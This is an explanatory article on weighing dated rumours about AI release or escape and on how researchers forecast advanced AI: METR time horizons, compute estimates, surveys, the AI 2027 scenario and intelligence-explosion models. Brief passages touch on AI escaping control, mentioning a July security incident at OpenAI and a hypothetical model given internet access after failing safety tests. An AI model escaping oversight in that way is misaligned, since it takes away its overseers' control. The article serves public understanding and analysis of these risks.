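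The exact numbers are debatable. The post would look stronger if we counted only rumours in which AI was the danger, and weaker if we included all the posts that never reached a fact-checker. But the gap is too wide for either choice to matter much. An anonymous post would reach 34,000 only if people named a wrong date no more than about once every 90 years.

Repetition doesn't close the gap either. If ten thousand people copy one post, their copies add almost no evidence to the original. Independent sources help much more because the strength of their evidence multiplies. Two independent sources, each 185 times more likely to name the date if it is right than if it is wrong, would be enough, since 185 times 185 is about 34,000. That's why fact-checkers try hard to find out whether two reports trace back to the same person.

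A product launch is much more likely to fall on any given day, so a predicted date needs weaker evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind launched products about once every twelve days. At that rate, evidence only has to be about 100 times likelier if the date is right than if it is wrong to make a named day 90% likely. A dated announcement on the company's own website probably meets that standard, because companies seldom announce a launch day they don't expect to keep.

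### Five checks for a dated claim

Few people will do this sum when a frightening message arrives. These questions get at the same thing.

1. What exactly is supposed to happen? "They will set the AI free" could describe a product launch or a catastrophe. If nobody has defined the event, almost any news on the day will seem to fit.

2. Who is the source, and how could that person know? A name matters because a named person has something to lose by being wrong. It isn't enough on its own, since a famous scientist has no special access to another company's calendar.

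3. Why that day and not the day after? There should be a cause that operates on the date itself. The Y2K computer problem had one, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and the digits would roll over to 00 on 1 January 2000. The 17 November rumour had a real event on the right day, the US emergency alert test, but the test had no means of causing a blackout.

4. Has anyone confirmed it independently? This means someone with separate access to the facts. For OpenAI, such people now include staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which the company has brought in to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, as it explains in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

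5. What would show that the claim was wrong, and by when? The July incident is a reason to ask for a deadline as well as a date. More than two weeks passed between the start of OpenAI's security response and its public statement, so a quiet news day doesn't prove that nothing escaped. An honest prediction of a hidden event would say what evidence should come out and how long to wait for it.

A claim that fails the first check can't really be right or wrong, so the other four hardly matter. The third is the hardest to pass for anything like an escape, because a developer that knew the cause would remove it.

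### Trying the checks on three claims

An anonymous account might post, "My cousin works for the government. They are setting the AI free on the 9th. Take your cash out and tell everyone." An AI company might instead announce on its website that a named model will open to customers on the 9th. Kokotajlo's forecast, by contrast, names a year. In the conversation with Erdil, Patel asked about the prospect of extreme superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that AI would probably take over the whole process of AI research first, and that this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029.

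| Check | The anonymous post | The launch notice | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | No | Yes, customers can use the model | Mostly, though people could dispute when AI is doing all the research |
| Source placed to know | No, an unnamed cousin | Yes, the company decides | A named specialist, but nobody can know this yet |
| Reason for the date | None | The company chose it | Reasons to expect it soon, and no claim about a day |
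| Independent confirmation | Only copies of the post | Often, from partners or testers | Partial, since other forecasters share the concern but give different odds |
| Way to be wrong | None | The model isn't available on the 9th | Partly, once 2027 is over |

The cousin is the only part of the post that could count as evidence, and nobody can question the cousin. You could write back and ask which AI it is, who is releasing it, and what the sender will say on the 10th if nothing has happened. A sender with real information could answer at least the first two questions. The instruction to tell everyone is a reason for extra caution, because it helps the post spread without adding evidence.

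The launch notice does well on every check, but that makes only the launch credible. The launch could still be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was.

Kokotajlo's forecast looks weaker than the notice in the table, mainly because the question is much harder. Kokotajlo is open about the uncertainty and gives people something to plan around without claiming a precision that nobody has. The forecast is also difficult to refute. If people are still doing much of the research at the end of 2027, that alone won't show that the forecast was bad, since an event slightly more likely than not fails to happen nearly half the time.

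A warning about a specific day could, in principle, be credible. Suppose an employee of an AI company came forward by name, with documents showing that managers planned to give a particular model free access to the internet on a particular morning, although it had failed its safety tests. The predicted event would be clear, the employee would have access to inside information, and the plan would explain the date. Reporters could ask the company about it, and outside evaluators could check the test results. Managers might well change the plan once it became public, so the day could pass quietly even though the warning had been true. Someone judging the warning afterwards would need to look at the documents as well as at what happened that day.

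## How do researchers forecast when very advanced AI will arrive?

A serious forecaster defines an event, then assigns probabilities to the dates when it might happen. News reports usually pick one year from that range, and the choice matters a great deal because a single forecast contains several dates that could be reported as "the prediction".

### One forecast, several dates

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% each in 2029 and 2030. The other 45% covers every later year and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median date, when the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%, is the middle of 2030. The chance reaches 10% halfway through 2027, and someone responsible for safety might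 care most about that date.

Published forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave dates for an "automated coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group.

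| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Eli Lifland's 10% and 90% dates are 43 years apart. The range extends much further after the median than before it because the event can't come sooner than now but could take decades longer if current methods stall. These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

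### Extending the trend in task length

The most quoted evidence about AI progress is a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The chart uses a measure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

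METR hires professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, there were about a third that it solved on every attempt and about a third that it failed on every attempt. Its results on the rest were mixed.

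Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks by about 2030. Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

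Turning this into a date takes one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two lengths. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.1 doublings.

| Target length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months, so mid-2027 | 14 months, so early 2028 |
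| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months, so summer 2028 | 40 months, so early 2030 |

The arithmetic is easy, but all three inputs are shaky.

The current length is hard to measure because few tests are long enough for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discusses the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, so at the current pace the measurement error alone could move a forecast by 13 months. Human timings are scarce too. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that its human times are also mostly estimates.

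The doubling time depends on which years and tasks researchers include. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. A reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. So doubling a task's length doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount.

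The target length is mostly a matter of judgement. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues consider it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in April because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

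### Are the test tasks like real work?

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike the work in most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would be quicker.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. In real work, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated figures were 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

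If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the tests by about five doublings. At the current pace, that is a delay of 18 months, which is significant but hardly reassuring. However, Naam finds that the gap has been growing since June. If that continues, ability at real work is doubling more slowly than the chart suggests, and the forecast dates move back by much more than 18 months. Naam also answers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A few months of data from two companies is weak evidence of a long-term trend, but he is probably right about the size of the current gap, because other tests support it.

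In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of them good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and that every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

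### How much computing power would it take?

Another approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a very advanced AI, and when somebody will be able to afford it. The best-known early example is a draft report that Cotra wrote in 2020, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is a low guess for the computation needed. A very high guess is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted these and several guesses in between, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the largest sum anyone would spend. Her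 median date for such an AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Forecasters often combine hardware and efficiency into "effective compute". An algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a doubling of computing power. The waiting time then follows a formula much like METR's:

years needed = log(compute needed ÷ compute now) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

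If effective compute grew, say, tenfold a year, Cotra's lowest and highest guesses would be 17 years apart. But growth may not stay steady. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute to slow, before counting any help from AI in doing the research.

Later work has relied less on biology. In 2023 Epoch AI published a method based on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computation used in training and how well a model predicts text. The method estimates how much computation a model would need before its writing was indistinguishable from a person's over long passages. Epoch has since built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so forecasters can extend a single trend even after models score near the maximum on individual tests.

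The AI Futures Project's current model builds on this approach. It simulates the growth of effective compute and estimates how much an automated coder would require. Until this summer, it used METR's time horizons for that estimate. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Their preferred measure is uplift, where 1 means no help from AI. In a simple version of the forecast, they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

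The result depends heavily on the present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder arrives in September 2027 if the uplift is 4 and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

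The three versions of the full model, using time horizons, uplift and revenue, produced similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging. But the versions differ only in how they set the compute requirement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate methods would be.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers also survey the people who build AI. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest such survey, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

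Researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median was 2116.

These two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the change of wording moved the median by 69 years. Perhaps people picture a list of puzzles when they read "task" and a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the wording of the question.

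The format of a question matters too. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others gave its chance of happening by a given year. Grace's team had to combine both kinds of answer into one curve. Researchers who publish about AI aren't necessarily trained in forecasting, and those with strong feelings about the subject may be more likely to reply.

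The survey is also old for this field. It predates the AI agents that now complete a week's programming, and its medians are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of what researchers think at the end of 2026. The same team's survey a year earlier produced a median of 2060 for the task question, so the median forecast moved 13 years earlier in roughly one year.

### Panels and prediction sites

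The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies, and forecasters with strong track records.

LEAP asked experts about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, AI remains a useful assistant. In results from November 2025, the experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world, and that 28% would choose the slow one. This question can be resolved clearly, but it required the experts to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology.

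On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the best-known AGI question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The system must pass a long Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its parts. During 2025, the median forecast was in the early 2030s.

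An AI could transform office work and AI research without being able to assemble a model car. A company could also have such an AI for months before anyone announced it. The date on Metaculus could therefore be later than the event most readers have in mind, even if its forecasters are right about the question they were asked.

Combining many forecasts cancels out some individual mistakes, but not mistakes that all the forecasters share. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the groups that most underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress. Betting markets also reward people for being right, but only weakly when the answer is decades away.

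Forecasters also influence one another. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland recalls that in 2024 he moved his median AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

### What "2027" meant in *AI 2027*

Much of the public discussion about dates goes back to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates its programming and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

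*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, with its writers asking at each step what would most plausibly come next. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A story written this way has to include details that its own writers think improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story.

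The year in the title was the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024, and 2028 by the time they published. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

The story relied on a numerical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", which had two versions. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong.

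In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique. The main target was an option in the time-horizon version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and the waiting times add up to a finite total:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10D

D is the length of the first doubling. If it is 3.6 months, the formula reaches an infinite time horizon after 36 months, so it reaches any target, however demanding, within that time. The shape of the curve therefore largely determines the date, and the measurements influence it much less than a reader might assume.

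The forecasters chose such a curve because an AI that can run a one-year project may need few new skills to run a ten-year one, so the later doublings could be easier. But METR found that the data available at the time, which covered models released up to March 2025, fitted ordinary exponential growth much better than a hyperbolic curve.

In their reply, the forecasters conceded that a graph they had posted on social media didn't show a typical run of their model, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They also accepted that their forecast for RE-Bench didn't fit well with their forecast for time horizons. They defended their guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score, since the alternative was to fit no curve at all. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

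### How the dates have moved since

By January 2026 both men expected AGI later than they had at publication, and several newspapers reported that the prediction had been postponed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the reports for comparing the old mode with a new median. With the invented forecast at the start of this section, the same comparison would show a "delay" from 2027 to 2030 even though the forecast had not changed. The real change was smaller than the headlines suggested, though Kokotajlo's median had still moved later by more than two years.

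Then the dates came forward again.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
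| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier, citing faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the *AI 2027* story, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

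The November change was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

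Their main reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

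They then extended the new figures in several ways, some very simple. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, had a median of February 2027.

This is serious evidence, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because it said the material could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer. But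 in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence as a separate question.

### What people expect at the end of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, said in November that he had shortened his timeline. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

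Erdil expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo, with a median of 2040 for full automation. They can look at the same test scores and still disagree by many years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still expect advanced AI late, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Its example is the difference in views between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded.

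The AI company Anthropic predicted in 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most fields would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. The researcher also questioned what probability Anthropic had in mind, since some of its statements sound like more than 50% and others don't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met its September 2026 target for an automated "research intern" and is working towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

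| Who | What they are dating | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in 2025 | AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027, if nobody slows down |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Patel | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
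| Erdil | Full automation | 2040, as a median |

Some of these dates are compatible. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still need until 2040 to automate everything else, if building robots and factories takes that long. Forecasters also disagree, mostly about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to automating other work.

None of these forecasts gives an exact day. OpenAI comes closest by giving a month, but that month is its target, and the system it describes would work under human supervision.

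## How fast could progress go once AI improves AI?

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Kokotajlo and Lifland think likely, superintelligence might follow within months or take decades. Much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

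I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument leaves out that the better machine also faces a harder problem, because earlier machines have already made the easy improvements. If a machine is twice as clever as the one before it but the next improvement is four times as hard to find, progress slows down.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. He guessed that the second kind would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. His best guess, based on his model, was that takeoff would last about three years.

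That model assumed companies could keep buying more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked the narrower question of whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, on existing chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. Software can probably improve fastest, because a company can change its code in an afternoon, while a factory takes years to build.

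### A simple version of the feedback

Let I be all the AI research done so far, measured so that I = 1 on the day AI takes over the research. Let AI's capability, meaning how much research it can do in a given time on fixed hardware, be I raised to the power r. Each time accumulated research doubles, capability doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the research makes AI four times as capable.

Once AI does all the research, the total grows at a rate equal to AI's capability:

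dI/dt = Iʳ

One unit of time is how long it would take, at the starting pace, to double the total so far.

Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate in percentage terms, I^(r − 1). If r is exactly 1, this stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, it falls as I gets bigger, so AI keeps improving but at a slower and slower percentage rate. If r is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is hyperbolic growth. Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach any given amount of research:

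t = (1 − I^(1 − r)) ÷ (r − 1)

When r is above 1, the term I^(1 − r) shrinks towards zero as I grows, so t can never exceed 1/(r − 1). The total therefore passes every finite size before that time and becomes infinite when it arrives. (Heinz von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population has the same shape.)

| r | Units of time until infinity | Units until AI is 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
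| 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | Never | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | Never | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | Never | 23 |

If a unit is a year, changing r from 1.2 to 1.1 postpones infinity by five years.

Real progress can't become infinite. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and every algorithm needs some computation, so growth would level off before the date in the middle column. The last column is a better guide, although a thousandfold is an arbitrary target. The threshold at r = 1 also looks less dramatic there. Even though only AI with an r of 1.1 would become infinite in theory, AI with an r of 0.9 takes just two and a half times as long, roughly, to improve a thousandfold.

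### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson use r in essentially this sense, but their analysis also includes factors the short formula leaves out. For example, thousands of copies of an AI working at the same time would duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many researchers would produce less than twice as much research.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil and two colleagues got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. These estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither Stockfish nor image recognition software is much like a modern language model.

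In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden let r range widely, from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. In the simple formula, again with a unit of one year, AI's capability becomes infinite in under five months if r is 3.6. If r is 0.4, software research alone would take more than 50,000 years to make AI a thousand times as capable, and better chips would have mattered far more by then.

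There is a further dispute about whether the historical estimates are too high. Some algorithms help much more when a company trains a bigger model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the problem with invented numbers:

- A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new algorithms in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient.
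- If the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵. On equal computing power, the gain is only 2.5 times.

The second figure applies to a software explosion, because computing power would barely grow during one. Davidson concludes that the bias is real but probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time.

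He may be right, but a small correction matters when the estimate is so close to 1. The growth rate depends on the logarithm of the gain, so with these invented numbers an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Progress would then no longer become infinite in a finite time, and the thousandfold gain would take 11.5 units instead of 3.4. AI companies have the data to do this calculation properly, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

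### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Until this year, the debate was mostly theoretical. The best evidence now is a November assessment in which METR attributed most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute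 didn't explain the change.

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up for the researchers themselves:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI has sped up only the algorithms, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainties.
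2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and companies have no more computing power for experiments than they would have had anyway, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months it takes even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

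Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, although people aren't good at judging their own productivity. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

Both sides can use this calculation. If Cotra is right, AI already makes researchers about ten times faster, which few people expected by 2026. But that speed-up has only doubled the rate of progress, which suggests that something other than labour is holding research back.

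AI assistance may also not be the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Responding to METR's assessment in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents for that speedup because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was about the same size, so perhaps it came from the same one-off benefit of training models to reason.

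Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. It bases this claim largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different forecasts. If the gain was a one-off, Anthropic would progress at a faster but constant rate, whereas a gain that comes from AI should keep growing as AI improves.

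### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In late November, OpenAI published another kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would have been expected to slow.

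This doesn't mean that AI is getting better seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which produced much of the progress in between. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The earlier line was therefore nearly flat while the models improved a great deal, which makes the later line look steeper by comparison.

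The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. In the forum comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human research, followed by a few larger training runs, could produce the same bend in the graph without much help from AI. gw offers this as the explanation that alternatives should have to improve on, without claiming that it is certain.

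The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's unconfirmed hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which the loss doesn't capture.

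Pretraining at OpenAI has almost certainly sped up, but the published figures can't show how much of the speedup is due to AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods, possibly as early as 2027.

### Experiments need computers

People who expect a slower takeoff often point first to limited computing power. A human researcher has to train a model to find out whether a promising idea works, and so does an AI. If a company has a million brilliant AIs doing research but only enough computing power to run a hundred experiments at once, most of them will be waiting to test their ideas.

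The simple model can include this. Suppose, as Cotra does, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Research then accumulates in proportion to the square root of AI's capability:

dI/dt = √(Iʳ) = I^(r/2)

Now r has to be above 2 for an explosion. With an r of 1.2, the exponent is only 0.6, and growth fades.

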